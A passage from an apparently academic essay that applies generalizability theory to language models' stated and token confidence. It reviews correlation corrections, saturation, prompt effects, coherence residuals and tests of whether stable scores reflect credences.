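*A Multivariate Generalizability Analysis of the Multistate Bar Examination* (Yin, 2004) applied this method to an American law examination with six sub-tests. The universe scores for constitutional law and contracts correlated at 0.85, averaged over six sittings. The variance components imply that the observed scores on these two sub-tests, which had 33 and 34 questions, correlated at only about 0.5.

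### Correcting for unreliability

A researcher who has only an observed correlation can estimate the correlation between universe scores by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of S × reliability of T)

If stated and token confidence correlate at 0.10 and each has a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.10/√(0.50 × 0.50), or 0.20. Unreliability therefore explains some of the weakness of the observed correlation, but not most of it. For the universe scores to correlate perfectly, both reliabilities would have to be 0.10. With 500 questions, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.37, even if the reliabilities are known exactly.

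The reliabilities must reflect the full range of conditions the conclusion is meant to cover. A reliability estimated by repeating one prompt would not correct for the effects of template and format.

#### Errors that both measures share

The formula assumes that the two measures have unrelated errors. In the invented example, scores from a single shared template correlate at 0.49, and the formula raises this to 0.83 instead of the correct 0.60 because it treats the shared error as agreement. Using different templates for the two measures would avoid the problem.

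Correcting a correlation for unreliability can even give an impossible value above 1. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives synthetic data in which ten people respond to six tasks and each response is scored on two criteria. The average scores on the two criteria correlate at 0.73 and have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.59, so the correction gives 1.18. The correlation estimated from the covariance components is 0.87.

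Positively correlated errors make the corrected correlation too high. They therefore can't explain why stated and token confidence agree so little.

#### Saturated scores

Saturation can lower a correlation in a way that the formula doesn't correct for. Suppose a model always writes 50 for the 10% of questions with the lowest token confidence and 95 for all the others. Its stated confidence is perfectly reliable and depends only on token confidence. But if token confidence is normally distributed in log-odds, the two correlate at only 0.58, and the correction leaves that value unchanged because both reliabilities are 1.

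If the few low scores instead fall on different questions each time, reliability is close to zero and the formula divides by a very small number. If both reliabilities were 0.05, it would turn an observed correlation of 0.10 into 2.

#### Rank correlations

The formula also assumes that each observed score is a universe score plus an independent error, which is not true of ranks. This makes a negligible difference for normally distributed scores. In the example with reliabilities of 0.50, applying the formula to rank correlations gives 0.198, and the true rank correlation between universe scores is 0.191. The difference may not be negligible when many scores are tied, as they usually are in stated confidence. An ordinal model that estimates the covariance between the underlying continuous scores would be safer.

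### Evidence from inside one model

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared stated and token confidence in Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer trivia questions and recorded the probability of each answer token. In a second prompt, they showed the model each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

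Six summaries of the token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence across 3,000 questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. The summaries were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities, and the values for the first and last tokens. The minimum alone explained just as much.

The first prompt had also asked for a confidence label, so the correlation between the two prompts' labels gives a rough estimate of their reliability. It was 0.63, even though the answers were the same and random sampling was off. Correcting the 0.32 correlation for this unreliability gives 0.32/√0.63, or 0.40.

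That calculation treats token confidence as perfectly reliable. It may be within one context, but Kim and Kang found large effects of context. If its reliability across contexts were 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 0.57. For the universe scores to correlate perfectly, the reliability would have to be about 0.16. A reliability that low is conceivable if the universe includes prompts as different as a bare question and a request for a short guess, but less plausible if every prompt asks for a short answer.

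Shared errors don't seem to have inflated the result. Average token log-probability correlated at 0.23 with the confidence stated in the same run and at 0.29 with the confidence stated later.

Some of the overlap may also arise because both measures tend to be higher when the answer is correct. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.75 for average token log-probability and 0.71 for stated confidence. The model answered 77% of questions correctly, and at that accuracy two normally distributed scores with these AUROCs and nothing else in common would correlate at about 0.12.

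#### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues also looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Activations at the line break just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance in stated confidence, beyond the six summaries.

These activations also influence the label. Copying them from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence lowered the model's label, while copying them from another high-confidence question had less effect. Interfering with the activations just before the answer, which determine the probabilities for its first token, did not change stated confidence. The model therefore does not seem to derive its label directly from the probability of its answer.

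The line break comes before the request for confidence, and later text in a prompt cannot affect activations at an earlier token. Rewording the request or replacing labels with numbers therefore leaves the activations at the line break unchanged. These activations could be the source of a stable component in stated confidence.

However, later parts of the prompt can change how the model turns these activations into a reply. In a separate comparison of formats, Kumaran and colleagues found that the same model's numbers and labels correlated at no more than 0.38. They did not test different wordings within a format.

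They interpret the extra 38% as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but the statistical model learned to predict the label itself, so it would also capture a tendency to give high labels to questions about certain subjects, whether or not the answers were better.

### Evidence from many models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks, with up to 200 questions per task. The models chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options, so it depended less on other ways the model might have phrased its answer.

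Within a single combination of model, task and prompt, the two scores had an average correlation of only 0.135. If both had a reliability of 0.50, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.27.

The averages for whole combinations correlated more strongly, at 0.48, so combinations with high average token confidence also tended to have high average stated confidence. This correlation is little help in deciding which of a model's answers to trust. Part of it arises because models trained to follow instructions scored higher than base models on both measures. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was almost exactly zero.

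The correlation between questions also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and colleagues report results from two templates, which also contained different example scores:

| Task | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining concepts | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Cause and effect | 0.14 | −0.09 |

The correlation averaged about 0.35 across all eight tasks with either template. This is well above the average for all the models, so the agreement is weaker for some models than for others.

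#### A narrow range of scores

Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that many internal states lead to the same number. In a regression over 363 combinations, the correlation was higher where stated confidence varied more, even after accounting for the model, the task and other features. Token confidence can saturate too, and was often close to 1 in the larger instruction-trained models.

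Two saturated scores can't correlate strongly, so the correlation of 0.135 may greatly understate how much the underlying quantities agree. But the regression does not show that spreading the scores out would make them agree. Models might use a wider range of numbers when they have more information to express.

#### Praise, criticism and nonsense

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put a short remark before the task. Some remarks praised the model's earlier answers, some criticised them and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

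| Remark | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Stated confidence rose with both praise and criticism, which suggests that it responds to something other than evidence about the answer. If praise counted as evidence that the model is good at the task, criticism should have lowered its confidence.

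Because the correlation fell as well, the remarks must have affected some questions more than others, possibly because they pushed more scores towards the top of the scale, where there was less room for differences. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not significantly change the average or the correlation.

### What the correlation of 0.086 measures

Ghosh and colleagues report an even lower correlation, but it does not involve token confidence. For each question, they sampled ten answers and recorded whether these differed in meaning more than was typical for that model and question set. They then trained a classifier to predict this from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Across all models and question sets, the classifier's output had a rank correlation of 0.086 with stated confidence.

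The classifier therefore predicts whether a question will produce inconsistent answers, not whether a particular answer is probable. Some of its information may come from the question's wording. In 9 of 11 factual recall cases, the classifier at the earliest depth where it worked did no better than one that used only the words of the question.

Correcting the 0.086 for unreliability would not be very informative. The result would be 0.24 if we took the correlation of 0.126 between numbers and labels as the reliability of stated confidence and assumed the classifier was perfectly reliable. But these are rank correlations pooled over five models, and the stated numbers are heavily saturated. Neither 0.086 nor the 0.83 found after calibration is a good estimate of how strongly universe scores correlate within one model.

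### Three explanations for weak agreement

Token confidence may reflect how likely the model is to produce a particular answer in particular words, while stated confidence may reflect a later assessment of that answer. The experiments on Gemma support this view, since interfering with the activations that determine the first answer token left stated confidence unchanged. But they don't rule out a common cause, since the same knowledge about rivers could make "the Danube" a probable answer and lead the model to rate that answer highly.

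Alternatively, both scores may reflect the same quantity but measure it poorly. Saturation makes this a serious possibility for many of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. It is less plausible for Gemma, which used both ends of the label scale reasonably often. Even for Gemma, the conclusion depends on how reliable token confidence is across contexts, which nobody has measured for the same questions.

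A third possibility is that stated and token confidence both reflect one quantity, mixed with habits of style. A model might habitually write 95 after history questions and 80 after medical ones, while its token confidence rises for answers with familiar wording. Both habits could persist across templates, so averaging over more templates would not remove them. The effect of irrelevant remarks shows that stated confidence has some such component, but not how large it is.

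| Explanation | Correlation between universe scores | Stable part found in only one score |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities | Below 1 | Helps to predict correctness |
| One quantity read out badly | Close to 1, once the scores are not saturated | Almost none |
| One quantity mixed with style | Below 1 | Does not help to predict correctness |

Covariance components alone can't show whether stated and token confidence measure different quantities or the same quantity mixed with style, since either would produce a correlation below 1. A study would also need data on which answers are correct. It could then test whether stated confidence predicts correctness among questions with the same token confidence, and whether token confidence predicts correctness among questions with the same stated confidence. These tests should use averages over many templates, because when one score is measured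 with noise, the other can improve the prediction even if both reflect the same quantity.

In the basic design, a researcher would ask one open model several hundred questions with fixed answers. The researcher would measure stated confidence under one set of templates and token confidence under another, with at least two formats for stated confidence and two equivalent wordings of each answer. Questions on which either score is saturated under every template would provide little evidence about whether the two scores agree.

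Three changes to the prompts would test this further. Adding a passage that gives the lengths of both rivers should move both scores if they reflect one credence. Adding praise should mainly affect stated confidence if praise changes only style. Replacing the answer "the Danube" with "the River Danube" should mainly affect token confidence if that score depends on wording. However, Kim and Kang found that stated confidence can also respond to the form of an answer.

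Even a high correlation between universe scores would need checking. In Yin's analysis, criminal law and evidence correlated at 0.94, although they are different subjects. Stated and token confidence could likewise correlate because both are high on questions that are easy for any model. A second model would help separate this effect from confidence specific to the first. If the first model's stated confidence correlates as strongly with the second model's token confidence in the same answers as with its own token confidence, the shared part probably reflects how easy the questions are.

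## Whether the stable part is a credence

Suppose a model's confidence scores pass every test of reliability. The questions keep their order under new templates and formats, and stated and token confidence largely agree after correction for error. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a credence about each question and that the universe score estimates it. The argument would run as follows:

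1. If a model has a credence in a proposition, that credence shows up under every fair way of asking about it.
2. A G study measures how far the scores agree across fair ways of asking.
3. So a large question component is evidence that the model has credences, and a small one is evidence that it does not.

The conclusion is only that stable scores are evidence of credences, so a few stable scores that are not credences would not refute it. But to be evidence, stable scores must be more likely from a model with credences than from one without. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that the model has credences, and expects a large question component 80% of the time if it does and 60% if it doesn't. Finding one then raises that probability only to 57%. If further checks ruled out most other causes of stable scores and lowered the 60% to 20%, the same finding would raise the probability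 from 50% to 80%.

A small question component is also weak evidence that a model lacks stable credences, unless the questions differ in difficulty and the scores are not saturated. A model that is equally sure of 50 facts has a question component of zero, however stable its credences are.

How much we can infer from stability also depends on what a credence is. If it is a real mental state, as Keeling and Street take researchers to mean, agreement between prompts is at most evidence of one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from, but do not endorse, a different view, that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Agreement across ways of asking would then be a large part of having a credence.

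### Stable scores that ignore the answer

A model's confidence scores might reflect only how hard a question looks, such as 95 for questions about rivers and 60 for questions about treaties. Such scores could be perfectly stable even though they don't depend on the answer being scored. This is realistic, because Kim and Kang found that models gave right answers only slightly more confidence than plausible wrong ones.

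A G study with one fixed answer per question cannot detect this, because the answer is then a hidden facet. Suppose the researcher instead has the model rate both "yes" and "no" as answers to each question, in separate requests. These are invented universe scores in log-odds:

| | Danube, "yes" | Danube, "no" | Treaty, "yes" | Treaty, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence depends only on the question | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
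| Confidence depends on the answer | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the upper row, all the variance lies between questions. In the lower row, each question averages zero, so the question component is zero and all the variance lies between answers to the same question. A study that collected only the "yes" scores would find 2 and 0.5 in both rows.

A researcher interested in credence should therefore use at least two answers per question and report the variance between answers separately. Open questions have many wrong answers, so the scores for one right and one wrong answer need not cancel out, but their difference is still the relevant signal.

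Scores that depend only on the question could still express a credence in some other proposition. A pupil who hears that the next question is about rivers may reasonably expect to get it right, and that expectation is a credence about the pupil's own performance rather than about rivers.

Some evidence suggests that confidence is more than a reaction to the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to predict Gemma 3 27B's confidence on multiple-choice questions from its activations. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted almost nothing. Activations after the options explained up to 58% of the variance in token confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Confidence therefore depends on the options, although the model could still be reacting to how hard the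 choice between them looks.

### Stable scores that contradict each other

Rational credences obey the laws of probability, but stable scores need not. Under every template, a model might give 80% to the claim that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper and 40% to the claim that it is not.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked for subtler contradictions in seven frontier models. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and their past records are evidence of how careful they are. One request asks for the probability that the plant will close. Separate requests ask how likely it is that a particular newspaper is careful, and how likely closure would be if that newspaper were careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for a careful newspaper, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. By the law of total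 probability, the probability of closure is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

If a model gets these three probabilities right but answers the direct question with 0.40, its answers are inconsistent. Potash measures the inconsistency by the *residual*, the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds implied by the other answers. Here the residual is −0.405 − (−0.814), or about 0.41.

#### Separating contradiction from noise

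A single residual might reflect only the wording of the requests. Potash therefore repeated 83 such comparisons in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The residual for comparison i under wording k is

r(ik) = μ(i) + e(ik)

where μ(i) is the part that persists across wordings and e(ik) is noise. The two estimates are

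noise² = average over comparisons of the variance of their three residuals

persistent² = average over comparisons of (mean residual)² − noise²/3

The subtraction removes the noise left in the averages, as it does for the question component in a G study. Potash sets negative results to zero.

Residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average zero, which suggests instability without a lasting contradiction. Residuals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.4, which suggests a contradiction that rewording does not remove.

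Two of the models show why the distinction matters. The last column of the table below is the squared persistent residual divided by the sum of the two squares.

| Model | Persistent residual | 95% interval | Noise | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.53 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 24% |

With a single wording, GLM and Gemini look equally incoherent: the average size of the residual is 0.26 for both. Averaging over many wordings would remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave Gemini with a typical residual of about 0.28. Gemini's residuals also differ from item to item, so subtracting a constant would not remove them.

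The intervals for the persistent residuals overlap, so the difference between the two models is uncertain. Potash used each wording only once, so the noise includes variation from random sampling as well as from wording. All the requests asked for a number between 0 and 1 and introduced the hypothetical information about the newspaper in the same way. Some of the persistent residual could therefore be specific to that format.

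Persistent contradictions are not universal. The estimate was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval up to 0.14.

#### Whether incoherent credences are still credences

People's degrees of belief are often incoherent too, so incoherence need not show that a model lacks credences. *Are language models rational?* treats coherence as a norm for credences, not a condition for having them. A model that gives 80% to a claim and 40% to its negation can have both credences, even though the combination is irrational.

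The case for the norm rests on a 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose we penalise each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the Danube is longer, the credences of 0.8 and 0.4 receive a total penalty of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If it is not, the total is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would receive 0.18 and 0.98, so they are closer to the truth either way. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever the facts are.

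This argument applies only to a system that aims at the truth. According to *Are language models rational?*, a model trained only to predict text lacks this aim, because its internal states succeed if they match the text, whether or not the text is true, and so they are not beliefs. Training a model to be truthful can change this. On this account, stability alone is not enough for a credence, since a model trained only to predict text could give perfectly stable scores.

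Contradictory scores may also come from coherent credences that the model reports badly. Similarly, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats credence as hidden and notes that an apparent violation can come from either the credence or a faulty assumption in the method of estimating it.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a newspaper is careful, 0.9 that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful, and 0.1 that it will close if the newspaper is not. Its credence that the plant will close is 0.82, as coherence requires. But suppose the model halves the log-odds of every credence when it writes the number down. It then writes 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.68. The first three numbers imply a probability of 0.625 for closure, so the residual is about 0.25 in log-odds under every wording. This is almost as large as Gemini's persistent residual, even though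 the model's credences are coherent.

### What else a belief-like state would need

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. They look inside the model because they doubt behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. For instance, a researcher can offer a model money for accurate probabilities, but the model cannot receive the money, and the offer may not work as an incentive.

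| Condition | What it requires | What a G study of confidence can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Nothing, without data on which answers are correct |
| Coherence | Related claims fit together, and rephrasing a claim makes no difference | A test of rephrasing |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the representation works across subjects | A comparison between subjects, if the study covers several |
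| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | Nothing, without measures of behaviour or interventions |

Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's activations. One set of probes had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that matched it in the original data.

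Coherence has the same weakness, because many properties other than truth behave coherently. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of what most Westerners believe. A confidence score could depend on how often the training text repeats a claim. Such a score might be stable across templates and predict correctness well on ordinary questions, but still be high for popular errors. A set of common misconceptions would be a better test than more templates.

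### Whether confidence affects what a model does

If a score reflects a credence, it should also help explain the model's choices. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving models the option to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without that option, and the researchers calculated its token confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain.

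In the second round, GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its first-round confidence was 77%, and less often when its confidence was higher. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the amount of relevant text a search could find. Difficulty was measured by GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different positions, so confidence on a particular occasion mattered beyond the question's general difficulty.

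Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token confidence, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It therefore seems to contain information about the model's choices that token confidence does not.

#### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause. To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues computed the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations when it was more confident and when it was less confident. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

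The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it may have changed more than confidence. The researchers selected the questions by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

This problem also affects their estimate that about 67% of the effect came through confidence, because their confidence measure includes the change in the probability of abstaining. A cleaner experiment would select the questions by the model's confidence when it had no option to abstain, then test whether the same intervention changes abstention.

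#### One number for many decisions

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number can predict several kinds of reply. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some form in three of them and for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet, in the other 13.

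The statistical model gives each case one hidden value, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt j,

log-odds of "yes" = α(j) + β(j) × log-odds of z

where β(j) is positive. A prompt can make "yes" more common overall, through α(j), or make the decision depend more strongly on z, through β(j). It cannot reverse the order of two cases. If the model of the replies fits well, there is little of the question-by-format interaction that reorders questions.

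A model with one hidden value per case, z, fitted the most capable language models well. The researchers estimated z from the probability replies to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the probability replies. These predictions put pairs of replies in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker language models. Giving each case two hidden values did not improve the predictions. For the best language models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other replies together.

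This is better evidence of a credence than a large question component from a single format, because a tendency to write particular numbers would not by itself predict which bets a model accepts. It also suggests that the weak agreement between formats in smaller models may not hold for the strongest ones.

As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. For instance, every prompt about a patient included the patient's medical data, so a model could calculate a new risk estimate each time, and the estimates would agree without any lasting belief about the patient. This might not matter to someone who defines beliefs by their use in prediction, but someone who thinks of a credence as a state that persists between requests would want to test the models on questions whose answers they must recall from training.

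### Why unstable scores do not rule out a credence

The premise that a credence shows up under every fair way of asking is too strong, because the process that turns a credence into a reply can fail. Keeling and Street point out that random sampling alone can make a model state a number other than its credence. They suggest that a person with a credence of 95% might likewise report 93% one time and 97% another.

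Differences between formats can also come from the rule that turns confidence into a decision. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the wording they had used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A researcher who used only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma had no confidence on which to base a decision to abstain.

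GPT-4o followed the instruction but did not apply the threshold literally. When the threshold was 46% and its confidence was 80%, it still abstained about half the time. Smolin and Wilder found similar distortions in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to take an action if the prompt described it as a bet. These models' numbers and decisions may depend on a common state even though they are inconsistent with each other.

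*Are language models rational?* defines a model's credence in p by its response to one question, "Is it the case that p?", so on its account the premise fails for a different reason. The definition excludes replies that neither assent nor dissent, so a model that assents with probability 0.6 and dissents with probability 0.2 has a credence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Other wordings might give other numbers, but these would not change the credence.

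#### Credences that depend on context

The credence itself may also change with the context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a case.

An ordinary G study would count this variance as error between runs. But a model that noticed a suspicious vote in the werewolf game may have a different credence from one that overlooked it. If so, the credence belongs to the model together with its reasoning so far, and the researcher should treat that combination as the object of measurement. Replies after one piece of reasoning still helped predict replies after another, so the credences in different conversations probably have a common part.

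New evidence should change a credence, so stability across wordings is different from resistance to new information. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure the latter. For a statement P that a model believes, their measure is

γ(P) = share of the other statements x that the model does not reject for which Pr(P | x) > t

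where t is the threshold for belief. They estimate these probabilities from the model's activations. For example, a model might find "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable but also consider "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile.

Across 12 models, the probability of a statement typically explained less than half of the variance in γ. Dies and colleagues also compared statements to which a model assigned equal probability. In 83% of model-subject combinations, the less stable beliefs changed more on average when a user challenged them. Two questions with identical universe scores may therefore differ in how easily an argument could change the model's confidence, and a G study that keeps the evidence constant cannot detect this difference.

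### Measurement error and imprecise credence

A person asked about an obscure treaty might think a claim about it is between 40% and 70% likely to be true, with no reason to prefer any number in that range. Philosophers who accept such *imprecise* credences represent them with sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) are two of the main books on the subject.

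If a model's credence is imprecise, one template might elicit 45 and another 65 without either being wrong. The premise that a credence shows up under every fair way of asking could then hold for the range but not for any single number.

This range is easy to confuse with the confidence interval around a universe score, which measures the researcher's uncertainty about the average. Suppose that 16 templates give the treaty question an average of 0.5 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√16, or 0.2, so the 95% interval for the universe score runs from about 52% to 72%. With 400 templates and the same standard deviation, it would narrow to about 60% to 64%. The range of an imprecise credence is a property of the model, so asking more often would not narrow it.

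The spread between templates does not shrink as templates are added either. Variance components from ordinary confidence scores cannot distinguish an imprecise credence from a precise one that the model reports inconsistently. The range within one standard deviation of the average is 43% to 79%, which could be the range of an imprecise credence. A model with a precise credence of 62% could also produce exactly the same scores, and so the same question-by-template component, if each template distorted its reply by a different amount.

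#### A test with two-sided bets

Bets might help distinguish a precise credence from an imprecise one. Suppose a ticket pays 100 points if the treaty claim is true and nothing otherwise. A model that tries to maximise its points and has a precise credence of 62% should buy the ticket at any price below 62, such as 55, and sell it at any price above 62. If its credence instead spans 40% to 70%, it has no clear reason to buy or sell at 55, and might refuse both.

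The researcher could offer to sell the ticket in one request and to buy it in another, with the same template for both. If templates only distort a precise credence, the model should accept one of the offers under almost every template, though which offer it accepts may vary. If it refuses both offers under most templates, an imprecise credence is more plausible.

A model might also refuse both bets because it is loss-averse. To check this, the researcher could offer similar bets on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 62 of the 100 balls are red. A loss-averse model should be reluctant to take these bets too, but a model with an imprecise credence about the treaty should not. Smolin and Wilder's bets cannot settle the question because they all paid out only if the event occurred.

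### An average over prompts that someone chose

Even a stable universe score might be only an average over prompts that the investigator happened to choose. Keeling and Street raise a version of this problem when they note that a model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and that treating either as the credence would be arbitrary. They consider combining the responses to equivalent prompts, but object that we would need an independent reason to think the result reflects the model's credence.

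The choice of scale makes the problem worse. If one template gives 99% and another gives 50%, averaging the probabilities gives about 75%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 91%. Generalizability theory works with either scale, so it can't be used to determine which of these numbers, if any, is the model's credence.

An average can also look more coherent than any of the replies it combines. Suppose one template gives 80% to a claim and 40% to its negation, while another gives 60% and 20%. The averages are 70% and 30%, which sum to 100%, although neither template's pair does. GLM 5.3's residuals follow a similar pattern if its persistent residual is close to zero.

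The definition in *Are language models rational?* avoids averaging by relying on one question, which exposes it to Keeling and Street's complaint that it favours one wording over others that mean the same. A defender could answer that a definition may choose a standard question, much as scientists choose a standard temperature for comparing the volumes of gases. That would make the scores comparable, but it would not show that the standard question reveals more about the model than another.

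A better reply is to test whether the common value helps predict new choices. An average can be taken of any set of numbers, even unrelated ones, but it need not predict anything outside that set. Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model to two ways of framing a decision and predicted choices under a third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted choices in another. For the most capable models, these predictions remained accurate. An arbitrary average would be unlikely to do this, so the common value seems to capture something about how the models respond beyond the prompts used to estimate it.

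A study of confidence could make a similar check with prompt templates written by two authors. If the two sets of universe scores agree closely after correction for error, neither author's choices explain the result. Both sets could still share a bias, such as higher scores for familiar subjects.
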